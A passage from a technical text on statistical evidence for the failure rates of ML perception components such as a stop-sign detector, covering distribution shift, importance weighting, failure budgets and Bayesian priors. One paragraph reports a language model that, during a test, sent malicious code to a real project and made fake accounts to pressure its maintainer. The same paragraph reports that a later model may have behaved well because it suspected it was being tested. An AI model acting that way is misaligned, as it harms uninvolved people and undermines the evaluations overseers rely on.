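The third option is to build a constraint into the model. D'Amour and colleagues studied a network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and found that its predictions depended partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. When they removed the time stamps and retrained the network, its held-out score was just as good. One would expect this if the model can predict equally well without the shortcut. If it can't, the constraint lowers its score on data where the shortcut works. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on images chosen to break shortcuts, and the models improved on such images but got worse on ordinary ones.

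Constraining a model's inputs can guarantee, without testing, that the model does not depend on a particular cue. For example, a detector that receives only greyscale images cannot depend on the colour red. But the detector then loses a useful cue, and the team would still have to test it on bleached signs, because bleaching also makes the white letters harder to see.

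## What happens when field inputs differ from the test data?

Detector B, which relies on stop signs being red, fails once in a million approaches in the area its test images came from and once in 50 in the sunny town. A larger test in the same area would have confirmed the first rate without revealing the second. The rates differ because of distribution shift, which means the field inputs have a different distribution from the test data.

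### Three things that can change

A labelled example consists of an input x and the right answer y. There are two ways to write its probability:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes, so some inputs become more common and others rarer. In winter, for example, more signs are covered in snow. The right answer for each picture stays the same, because a snow-covered stop sign is still a stop sign.

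In a label shift, P(y) changes, meaning that the classes occur with different frequencies. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of images with a sign and falsely reports a sign in 0.1% of images without one. If half of the test images show a sign, one report in 1,000 is false. On a road where only one image in 1,000 shows a sign, the same error rates make half of the reports false, so the car brakes for signs that aren't there as often as for real ones. The probability of failure on demand does not change, since only real signs count as demands.

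In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. A round sign with the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany and 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour, in Britain. A component that passed its tests in Britain would wrongly report 80 kilometres per hour for every such sign in Germany.

### How far can the failure probability move?

Write P for the test distribution and Q for the field distribution. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set B of inputs:

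$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_B|Q(B)-P(B)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|Q(x)-P(x)|.$$

A model's failure probability is the probability of drawing an input on which it fails. The total variation distance between the test and field input distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs, including the set on which the model fails. If the right answers stay the same, the failure probability can therefore change by at most this distance.

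The probabilities of the five possible images differ between the southern town and the mountain town by 0.05, 0.02, 0.0105, 0 and 0.0195, and half the sum of these differences is 0.05. The detector's failure probability rises by only 0.0195, because snow is its only weakness that is more common in the mountains. For a detector that failed on every sign at night, in rain or under snow, the failure probability would rise by the full 0.05, from 0.099 to 0.149.

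For a claim of 10⁻⁴, a tiny distance is enough to do damage. Suppose a share η of field inputs is of a kind that the test set does not contain, and the detector fails on that kind with probability q. The rest resemble the test inputs, on which it fails with probability p. Then

$$p_{\text{field}}=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,q.$$

If the detector always fails on the new kind of input (q = 1) and one field input in 10,000 is of that kind, the failure probability in the field is at least 10⁻⁴ even if p is zero. A claim that this probability is below 10⁻⁴ is then false, whether the team has run 30,000 failure-free tests or 30 million.

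The team could look for such inputs by collecting images in the field. By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, it would need about 30,000 independent approaches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a kind that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 approaches. Someone would also have to recognize that example as new. If the team labelled those 30,000 approaches and the detector passed them all, it would have its 10⁻⁴ claim directly, without needing to compare distributions.

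Comparing the two samples by computer doesn't avoid this problem. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts from a bound based on total variation distance and then drops it, partly because nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose a camera can produce 10¹² different pictures, and a team has 1,000 test images and 1,000 field images. If both samples come from all 10¹² pictures, each equally likely, the chance that they share a picture is about one in a million. If the test images come from one half of the pictures and the field images from the other, they share none. The distance between the distributions is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but in either case the team will almost certainly see 2,000 different pictures. Real images have more structure than this, so software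 can detect many differences between two samples, but failing to detect one is still weak evidence that none exists.

### Separate failure probabilities for clear weather and rain

If the team knows which condition will become more common, it can measure the failure probability in each condition separately and combine the results. Let π_c be the share of field approaches in condition c and p_c the failure probability there. Then

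$$p=\sum_c \pi_c\,p_c.$$

Suppose the detector fails on 0.0001 of approaches in clear weather and 0.002 in rain. In a region where 5% of approaches happen in rain, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.000195. In a region with 15% rain, it is 0.85 × 0.0001 + 0.15 × 0.002 = 0.000385. A carmaker could not calculate the second rate from the first alone.

If the shares are unknown, the team can use the failure probability in the worst condition as an upper bound, since a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. Patel and Jung use this to argue that a detector that meets its limit in every condition meets it under every mix. For example, 30,000 failure-free approaches in clear weather and another 30,000 in rain support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ for any mixture of the two. The claim is false only if the failure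 probability exceeds 10⁻⁴ in at least one of the conditions, and such a detector has at most a 5% chance of passing the test in that condition. This approach requires twice as many tests as a single known mix.

Patel and Jung say this argument has two requirements. First, every input must belong to exactly one condition, which is true of weather but not of distance, because one frame can show both near and far cars. The second, which is harder to guarantee, is that the inputs within each condition have the same distribution in the field as in the test. Suppose the failure probability of 0.002 in rain is an average of 0.0005 in light rain and 0.0155 in heavy rain, with one in ten rainy test approaches in heavy rain. In a region where half of rainy approaches are in heavy rain, the failure probability in rain is 0.008. With 15% rain, the total is then about 0.0013 instead of 0.000385. The team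 could split rain into light and heavy, but each new condition needs its own tests, and there will always be finer divisions that nobody has thought of.

A cruder limit needs only the largest ratio between field and test frequencies. If no input is more than c times as common in the field as in the test, every term in the sum for the failure probability grows by at most a factor of c, so

$$p_{\text{field}}\le c\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

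If rain rises from 5% of test inputs to 15% of field inputs and nothing else changes, the ratio is 3, so a failure probability of 0.000195 can rise to at most 0.000585. The total variation distance is 0.10, which would allow a failure probability of just over 10%, so the ratio is far more useful for rare failures. However, the ratio is infinite for untested kinds of input and gives no useful bound, so engineers have to reserve part of the permitted failure probability for those inputs.

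### Test sets with extra hard cases

Teams often fill a test set with difficult images on purpose. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, recommend this and try it on a stop-sign recognizer. They check which combinations of conditions the test set lacks, add images to fill the gaps, and measure the component again. They also add noise to images and look for patterns of activity inside the network that no test image has triggered. They take a drop in measured performance as a sign that the new images are good at exposing weaknesses. Performance dropped for both the stop-sign recognizer and a second component that finds railway tracks in images.

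This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting score does not estimate the failure probability in use. Burton wants test inputs both to represent the field and to be able to reveal failures, and a single unweighted test set can rarely do both. When failures are rare, a representative set consists almost entirely of easy images.

Importance weights can reconcile the two aims. The weight of an input is the ratio of its field probability to its test probability, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by P(x) gives

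$$p_{\text{field}}=\sum_x 1_f(x)\,Q(x)=\sum_x 1_f(x)\,w(x)\,P(x).$$

The team can therefore draw its tests from P, add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of tests.

Suppose the team tests 100,000 approaches, half of them in rain, for a region where 5% of approaches happen in rain. Each rainy approach gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each clear one gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With the earlier failure probabilities, the team should see about 100 failures in rain and 5 in clear weather. The raw failure rate is 105/100,000 = 0.00105, more than five times too high for this region. The weighted rate is (100 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9)/100,000 = 0.000195, which is correct.

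Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in a sample, because a few heavily weighted approaches dominate the result. If errors are equally common under every weight, the variance of the weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which leads to

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, this is 100,000²/(50,000 × 1.9² + 50,000 × 0.1²), or about 55,000. But this detector fails 20 times as often in rain, where the extra tests are. The last column of the next table accounts for this by giving the number of ordinary field approaches, with 5% rain, that would measure this detector's failure probability as precisely as the tests do.

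| Rain in the test set | Weight, clear | Weight, rain | Effective sample size by the formula | Equivalent field approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 19% | 1.17 | 0.26 | 89,000 | 142,000 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 55,000 | 102,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.05 | 5,500 | 11,000 |

Moderate enrichment makes the estimate more precise if the team has guessed correctly where the failures are. Too much enrichment makes it very imprecise, because each failure in clear weather then counts as 19. If the test produces no failures, the team cannot assume that the weaknesses are in rain, so it has to multiply the zero-failure bound by the largest weight. With half the approaches in rain, 100,000 tests without a failure show a failure probability below 0.000057 (1.9 × 3/100,000), instead of 0.00003.

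Calculating the weights also requires knowing the true frequency of each condition. If the team assumes 5% rain and the region has 15%, it will report a failure rate of 0.000195 instead of 0.000385, and a larger test will only make it more confident in the wrong figure. Weather records can provide the share of rain, but nobody records how many signs are half hidden by branches. Burton concludes that nobody can characterize the input distribution perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

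Weights cannot correct for every kind of enrichment. In Sahu and Carlan's process, engineers can filter new images by how badly the component does on them. An image's chance of entering the test set then depends on its test result, and weights for rain and clear weather do not correct for that. Importance weighting also assumes that the correct answer for a given input is the same in the field as in the original data. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) makes this assumption when it describes a guarantee for classifiers trained with such weights. The guarantee depends on the number of training examples, the classifier's complexity and the Rényi divergence, which grows as the weights become more uneven.

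### Can unlabelled field images replace labelled ones?

Cars in use record images all the time, and only the labels are expensive. Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that uses unlabelled images from both places. It applies to a family H of yes-or-no models with VC dimension d. If there are m unlabelled images from the test distribution and m from the field, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model h in the family satisfies

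$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda.$$

- **ε_S(h)** and **ε_T(h)** are the model's error probabilities on the test distribution (the "source") and in the field (the "target").
- **d̂** is a measure of how different the two sets of images are. For any two models in the family, one can count how often they disagree on the test images and how often on the field images. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of models, is d̂/2. No labels are necessary, because the count only compares outputs.
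- **The square root** is a margin for the limited number of images.
- **λ** is the smallest total of test error and field error that any single model in the family can achieve.

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves this smallest total. In the field, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree more often in the field than on the test distribution by at most d̂/2 plus the margin. On the test distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The field error of h is therefore at most its error on the test distribution plus d̂/2, the margin, and λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the two distributions.

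Engineers can estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell test images from field images. The distance is zero if the best classifier of a suitable kind does no better than guessing, and 2, its maximum, if that classifier is always right. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most families of models, so in practice the result is only approximate.

Even for very simple models, the margin is too wide to establish a low failure probability. For straight-line classifiers in a plane (VC dimension d = 3), with a million unlabelled images from each place and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.038, or 380 times a target of 10⁻⁴. Reducing it to 10⁻⁴ would take about 265 billion images from each place. Neural networks have a much higher VC dimension and would need far more.

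The term λ is a more basic obstacle because it includes the field error of h*, which nobody can measure without labelled field data. It can also be large when the two sets of images look identical (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020). Suppose a component must decide whether a car may drive at 70 kilometres per hour, and all the signs show 50. The right answer is "no" in Germany but "yes" in Britain, where signs use miles per hour. Any model that is right in one country is wrong in the other, so λ is 1, although d̂ can be zero.

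Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases they care about, where some model works well in both settings. They want to learn a good model for a new setting, for example by choosing how much weight to give a few labelled examples from it, and a λ of a few per cent can be small enough for that. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁴ requires λ to be below 10⁻⁴, which means that some model in the family must fail less than once in 10,000 field inputs. This needs separate evidence, because it is an equally strong safety claim about a different model.

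### How large are the effects in practice?

The best-known measurement comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set and tried to change nothing about how it was made. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels with the same instructions. The best model's accuracy still fell from 82.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on the new one. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which means its error rate almost tripled.

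Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: overfitting to the old test set, a difference between the old and new distributions, and chance. Chance explains very little, since the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most one percentage point. They attribute most of the drop to the difference between the distributions, partly because they could restore the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new candidate images. So a small difference in how people selected the photographs probably lowered the best model's accuracy by ten points.

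If that is right, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at least about 0.1, a thousand times the distance that can overturn a claim of 10⁻⁴. The models date from 2018 or earlier and their scores are outdated, but the lesson about careful copies of a dataset still applies. A carmaker that collects test images in one set of towns and sells cars in another has much less control over how its test and field images differ.

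Patel and Jung (2026) used real driving data to test thresholds across distances, from clear weather to rain, and from one place to another. For the change of place, they applied a threshold chosen on nuScenes to KITTI, with a detector of the same general design trained on KITTI. With one of their two uncertainty measures, the share of false detections that the threshold let through exceeded the limit on all five splits of the data, whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 10%. At the 10% limit, that share was about 25% on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

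The uncertainty measure separated false detections from correct ones better on KITTI than on nuScenes. The chance that a false detection had a higher uncertainty than a correct one was 0.905 on KITTI and 0.749 on nuScenes. But the KITTI detector's uncertainty values were lower overall, with a median of 0.12 for correct detections compared with 0.23 on nuScenes, so the same threshold was much more lenient. The team could correct this by choosing a new threshold on KITTI data. False detections were also more common on KITTI, at 55% of all detections compared with 35% on nuScenes, and a new threshold can compensate for that only by discarding more correct detections.

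These failures, too, appear only if the frames are treated as independent. The sensor, the streets and the trained detector also all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Underspecification makes the effect of a shift even harder to predict, because the same shift can affect two networks with equal test scores differently.

Whether an input is a test can itself affect a general-purpose language model's output. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) describes how Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, sent malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43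 runs. It had wrongly described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. Mythos 5 still attacked every time, so its belief that the target was simulated may not have caused the attack. A newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in these replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be undergoing an alignment test. If so, the absence of attacks is weak evidence about real use, and more tests of the same kind would not strengthen it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has recognized the simulation.

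## How can all sources of doubt be added into one failure figure?

A good test result can mislead because the field inputs change, some labels are wrong, or some cars use the detector outside its operational design domain. Engineers usually quantify the doubt due to test size and discuss the other doubts in words. Kläs and colleagues warn that with this approach, a team may overestimate the detector's safety by ignoring wrong labels, or reject a detector that is safe enough by ignoring its runtime warnings. They therefore quantify each factor and combine the numbers in one formula.

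### A failure budget for the stop-sign detector

The formula's total must not exceed the target failure probability of 0.002. If luck in testing were the only source of doubt, the test results could account for the full 0.002, which would allow just under 149 misses in 100,000 images at 99.99% confidence.

In practice, a driver may leave the detector's domain, public streets in Germany, by crossing into France, or Germany may change the design of its stop signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector fails on all of it. If p_test is the upper bound from the test and o the share of inputs from outside the domain, the earlier formula for untested kinds of input, with q = 1, gives

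$$p\le p_{\text{test}}(1-o)+o.$$

With o = 0.0005, as in their example, p_test can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005) = 0.0015.

A runtime monitor checks each output while the car is driving and flags doubtful ones. A flagged miss does not count as a failure, so the component can miss more often and still meet the failure budget. In the example, the monitor flags 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. The true share could be lower, so the calculation uses its lower bound at 99.99% confidence, c = 0.30. The factor (1 − o) in the formula becomes (1 − o − c), and the allowed p_test rises to 0.0015/0.6995 = 0.0021.

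A location check helps too. Suppose that half of the out-of-scope cases are cars outside Germany, and that satellite positioning catches 99% of those. The check then catches a share g = 0.495 of all out-of-scope cases, and the formula becomes

$$p\le p_{\text{test}}(1-o-c)+o(1-g),$$

which allows a p_test of 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues leave out more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A team can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm, but it has no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs to show how many the detector catches.

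Wrong labels lower the allowed p_test because they can hide misses. People and networks tend to struggle with the same images, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the allowed p_test falls by 0.001. With no other doubts included, the detector must then miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149. The next table gives the results for all four versions. Kläs and colleagues state the number of misses only for the first row, and the others come from the exact binomial bound.

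| Included in the calculation | Allowed p_test | Allowed misses in 100,000 (about) | Allowed p_test with 0.1% wrong labels | Allowed misses with 0.1% wrong labels (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Out-of-scope use, monitor | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| Out-of-scope use, monitor, location check | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

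In every row, labelling errors reduce the number of allowed misses more than out-of-scope use does. If the team rechecked its labels and cut their error rate to 0.01%, the allowed misses in the first row would rise from 64 to about 140, without any change to the detector.

### Does the calculation hold up?

The complete formula combines five numbers: the test bound, the out-of-scope share, the two detection rates and the labelling error rate. If each holds with 99.99% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 99.95% confidence in the combined claim. Raising the confidence in each number to 99.998% would restore 99.99% for the combined claim, and would reduce the allowed misses in the simplest case only from 149 to about 144.

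Kläs and colleagues also leave a small term out of the formula. A miss inside the domain leads to a failure only if the monitor does not flag it, so the correct factor is (1 − o)(1 − c), which equals 1 − o − c + oc. Dropping oc, which is 0.00015, makes the result too optimistic by about 0.0000003, a harmless error against a target of 0.002.

The monitor's detection rate is a bigger problem, because the example derives it from about 200 misses. A detector with 200 misses in 100,000 images fails every version of the test in the table. A better detector misses fewer signs, so it provides less data about its monitor. If it misses 100 signs and the monitor flags 43 of them, the lower bound c falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

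The team can avoid estimating c by testing the detector and the monitor together and counting only unflagged misses. With o = 0.0005 and correct labels, it can allow about 106 of these. If the monitor flags 42.5% of misses, 106 unflagged misses correspond to about 184 misses in total, whereas the separate estimates allow only 161. The combined test is therefore simpler and more lenient. Separate estimates are worthwhile mainly when a larger representative sample of misses is available elsewhere.

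No test on German streets can check the out-of-scope share, which takes up a quarter of the budget. Kläs and colleagues derive it from fleet data on where cars have been, recorded images, the rate at which signs have changed, and expert judgement. If the true share is 0.001 instead of 0.0005, the number of misses allowed in the second row of the table falls from 106 to 64. If it is 0.002, even a perfect test result is not good enough.

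They also let the out-of-scope share grow over time as streets and signs change, so the claim has an expiry date. For the detector that missed 100 of 100,000 signs, with correct labels and no monitor, the claim that the failure probability is below 0.002 expires when the out-of-scope share reaches about 0.0006.

The labelling error rate has to be measured as a share of real stop signs, not of all images. Suppose one image in ten shows a stop sign, and labellers overlook a sign in 0.1% of all images. They have then overlooked 1% of the signs, which is five times the whole budget. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate by comparing several labellers, but the comparison won't reveal a snow-covered sign that all of them overlooked.

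Finally, the calculation treats the 100,000 images as independent. Kläs and colleagues list autocorrelation among the threats to data quality but leave it out of the formula. If the images come from video and carry only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the detector is allowed to miss only 5 signs in those 10,000, or 0.05%, instead of 0.15%.

### Dividing the input space into cells

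The budget relies on a test set that represents the operational profile. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues estimate the profile explicitly. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and combine the results in the same kind of weighted sum as for clear weather and rain:

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,q_i,$$

where w_i is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and q_i is the probability that the model is wrong on an input from that cell. The method has four steps:

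1. **Choose the cell size.** The method assumes that inputs with different right answers are always at least some minimum distance apart. In a small enough cell, every input then has the same right answer.
2. **Estimate the weights w_i.** Kernel density estimation places a small hill of probability on each recorded input and adds up the hills.
3. **Find the right answer for each cell.** If the cell contains labelled data, their label applies. If it contains none, the model classifies random inputs from the cell, and its most common answer counts as right. If the labels in a cell conflict, q_i is set to 1.
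4. **Estimate q_i.** The team runs the model on random inputs from the cell and counts the wrong answers.

In an invented example, four cells have weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01, and the model is wrong on 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 30% of the inputs in them, respectively. The failure probability is then 0 + 0.0002 + 0.0009 + 0.003 = 0.0041.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on three artificial tasks in which each input is a point in a square:

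| Task | Cells | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

They attribute the low estimates to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But if the test data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, the ordinary test error estimates the same failure probability without any cells. An estimate almost ten times lower than the test error therefore needs a better explanation.

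The third step is a likely one. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell without data, that answer counts as right and the cell contributes nothing. In the four-cell example, a model that is wrong everywhere in the fourth cell has a failure probability of 0.0111, but the method gives 0.0011 if that cell contains no labelled data. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption where a model does worse than guessing, and suggest having people label more of these cells.

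The margins of error also look too small. For the main example, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which would give an upper bound of 0.88%. The printed bounds fit the formula only if the numbers in the variance column are standard deviations.

Images cause a more basic difficulty, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can approximately rebuild it from them. They compress handwritten digits into 8 numbers and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into 16, and estimate the operational profile in this smaller space. Then they test the model on slightly altered versions of randomly selected rebuilt images and take a weighted average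 of the results.

This makes the calculation feasible, at about 7 seconds per cell for CIFAR-10, but it adds assumptions, including that the compressed numbers capture everything that matters about an image. The margin of error covers only the random choice of cells, not errors in the estimated weights or in the results for each cell.

The method can still be useful for comparing models. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke mistakes. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for digits, photographs and a simulated underwater robot. But in a later trial with a small ground robot that recognizes five kinds of traffic sign, the average detection score on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80 with adversarial training. They conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it reduces accuracy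 this much.

For the stop-sign detector, the additional tests would mostly show how it responds to small changes to images the team already has. Slightly altering the pixels of a photograph taken on a dry day does not produce an image of a snow-covered sign.

### Keeping ignorance separate from failure

Subjective logic, a method for reasoning with uncertain beliefs, makes missing data visible. It describes the evidence for a claim by three numbers that add up to 1, called belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, they are

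$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

The 2 is the usual weight of the prior, and a larger number would make the uncertainty u fall more slowly. The expected success probability is b + au, where the base rate a is the success probability the team assumes before it has any data. With a = 0.5, this is the same as starting from a uniform prior, which treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

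Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, apply this to a network that recognizes signs for roadworks. The network found 470 of 480 signs, or 98%. This gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004, with a 95% interval for the true rate from 95.6% to 99.1%. Herd and Burton then discount the result for other weaknesses in the evidence. Each discount multiplies the belief and disbelief by b_T, the belief that the evidence can be trusted, and moves the rest into uncertainty. A discount for errors in the network's confidence scores lowers the bottom of the interval to 94%. A further discount for gaps in the test data lowers it to 91% if the data cover 99% of the specified combinations of conditions, and to 70% if they cover 90%.

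These discounts rest on judgement more than on statistics. Inaccurate confidence scores do not change the proportion of the 480 signs that the network found, so it is not obvious why they should widen the interval for that proportion. Herd and Burton describe the result as a measure of "subjective trust" and call for experiments to test how well it matches the actual statistical uncertainty.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate opinion for each driving situation, such as rain at night. They also form an opinion about how often each situation occurs, and combine these opinions into an overall result. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides the evidence between the possible situations. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, one missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 misses in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

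They tested the method with a current object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The table shows how many of the people in the images the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 58% |
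| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 25% |

The detector performs much worse in fog than the total suggests. Its expected detection rate in fog is 22% with a base rate of 0.1 and 28% with 0.9, while the rate in clear daylight is 65% with either. However, Herd and colleagues do not weight misses by how dangerous they are, and many of the missed people may be far away or mostly hidden. In the most extreme case, the images showed a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method then gives an expected detection rate of 33% and an uncertainty of 0.67, which mostly reflects the lack of data.

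When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, the expected share was still 65%, but the uncertainty was 21 times as high as for all images together. They conclude that the pooled result can be overconfident. But much of the increase comes from the arithmetic. A situation with n observations has an uncertainty of about 2/n and a weight proportional to n, so every situation adds about the same amount to the total. Splitting the images into 15 situations, for five kinds of weather at three times of day, therefore raises the uncertainty about 15 times, even if the detector does equally well in all of them. If the mix of situations in the field matches the test and the observations are independent, the ordinary pooled interval for the average is correct. The separate rows are therefore more informative than the combined uncertainty.

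Those rows can also be wrong. The 22 people in fog may come from only a few images, and people in the same image are not independent tests. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data. Assigning evidence to the wrong situation makes difficult conditions look easier. When Herd and colleagues deliberately counted results from clear days as results from fog, the expected detection rate in fog rose.

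An expected failure probability can also be well below an upper confidence bound. After 20 approaches in snow without a failure, subjective logic with a base rate of 0.5 gives an expected failure probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, while the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is 14%. A team can calculate a similar bound from the beta distribution behind the opinion, but it has to report that bound instead of the expected value.

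Opinions can also cover whole safety arguments. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) updates these opinions during operation and treats a violated safety indicator as evidence against the claim, not merely as more uncertainty. It is still unclear how far such scores can be trusted. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites a review by Graydon and Holloway, who concluded that quantitative confidence methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) adds that the scores themselves depend on subjective judgement.

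### How the methods treat missing data

All three methods need data that represent the conditions they cover, but they rely on judgement in different places:

| Method | What the team needs to know | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Failure budget (Kläs and colleagues) | Misses on a representative test set, the monitor's detection rate, the labelling error rate | The share of out-of-scope inputs |
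| Cells (Dong and colleagues) | The distribution of field inputs, the minimum distance between inputs with different right answers | The right answers in cells without data, the distribution of inputs within a cell |
| CUBICS (Herd and colleagues) | Successes and failures in each situation, how often each situation occurs | The list of situations, the base rate and its weight |

Suppose snow covers the sign on 0.05% of approaches and the team has no images of such signs. If the team puts snow outside the detector's domain, the failure budget adds the full 0.0005 to the failure probability. CUBICS with a base rate of 0.5 adds half of that, 0.00025, and reports complete uncertainty about snow. The cell method may add nothing, because without recorded images of snow it gives those cells almost no weight. Even if the team corrects the weight from weather records, the method judges the detector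 by the detector's own vote, so a detector that always answers "no sign" in snow is counted as correct.

The team should use the 0.0005 figure to support the 0.002 target, because 0.0005 cannot be too low as long as the share of snow is right. CUBICS is more useful for deciding which images to collect next, since a condition with little data appears as a row with high uncertainty.

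## How much can prior knowledge reduce the testing needed?

The base rate in CUBICS is a simple form of prior, a probability distribution that represents someone's beliefs about the failure probability before testing. The zero-failure bound uses no prior and requires about 30,000 failure-free tests for a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴. A team with good reasons to trust its detector may hope to need fewer.

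### Updating a belief after failure-free tests

Suppose an assessor thinks that a detector fails on either 1 in 100,000 approaches or 1 in 10,000, and assigns these rates probabilities of 75% and 25%. The detector then passes 10,000 independent tests. The probability of passing them all is 0.905 at the lower failure rate and 0.368 at the higher one. Bayes' rule multiplies the assessor's initial probability for each rate by the probability of passing at that rate, which gives 0.679 and 0.092, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The assessor is now 88% confident in the lower failure rate.

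In general, the assessor spreads the prior over all failure probabilities x between 0 and 1, and n failure-free tests multiply the belief in each value by (1 − x)ⁿ. The number of tests needed then depends heavily on the prior's shape. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three assessors whose beta priors all have a mean failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Their initial confidence that the true value is 10⁻⁴ or lower is 60%, 63% and 83%, and they need about 27,400, 20,000 and 4,800 failure-free tests respectively to raise it to 95%.

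If the detector failed hundreds of times, these differences would matter little. With no failures, the tests mostly rule out high failure probabilities, and the prior determines how much belief remains just above and below the target. Even priors that statisticians regard as neutral require different numbers of tests. The uniform prior requires almost exactly as many as the zero-failure bound, while the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, requires about 19,200.

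### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

Few assessors could justify choosing one of these curves over another. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only one belief, for example 75% confidence that the failure probability is 10⁻⁵ or lower. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the test, that the component meets the target.

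For a target of 10⁻⁴, the worst prior has all its probability at two points. The 75% must lie at or below 10⁻⁵, and the worst case is exactly 10⁻⁵, where a failure-free run is least likely. The other 25% lies just above 10⁻⁴. Any part of it at or below 10⁻⁴ would count in the detector's favour, and any part much higher would soon become implausible as the detector passes more tests.

Write θ for the stated confidence, ε for the failure probability it refers to, and b for the target. After n failure-free tests, the confidence c in the target is

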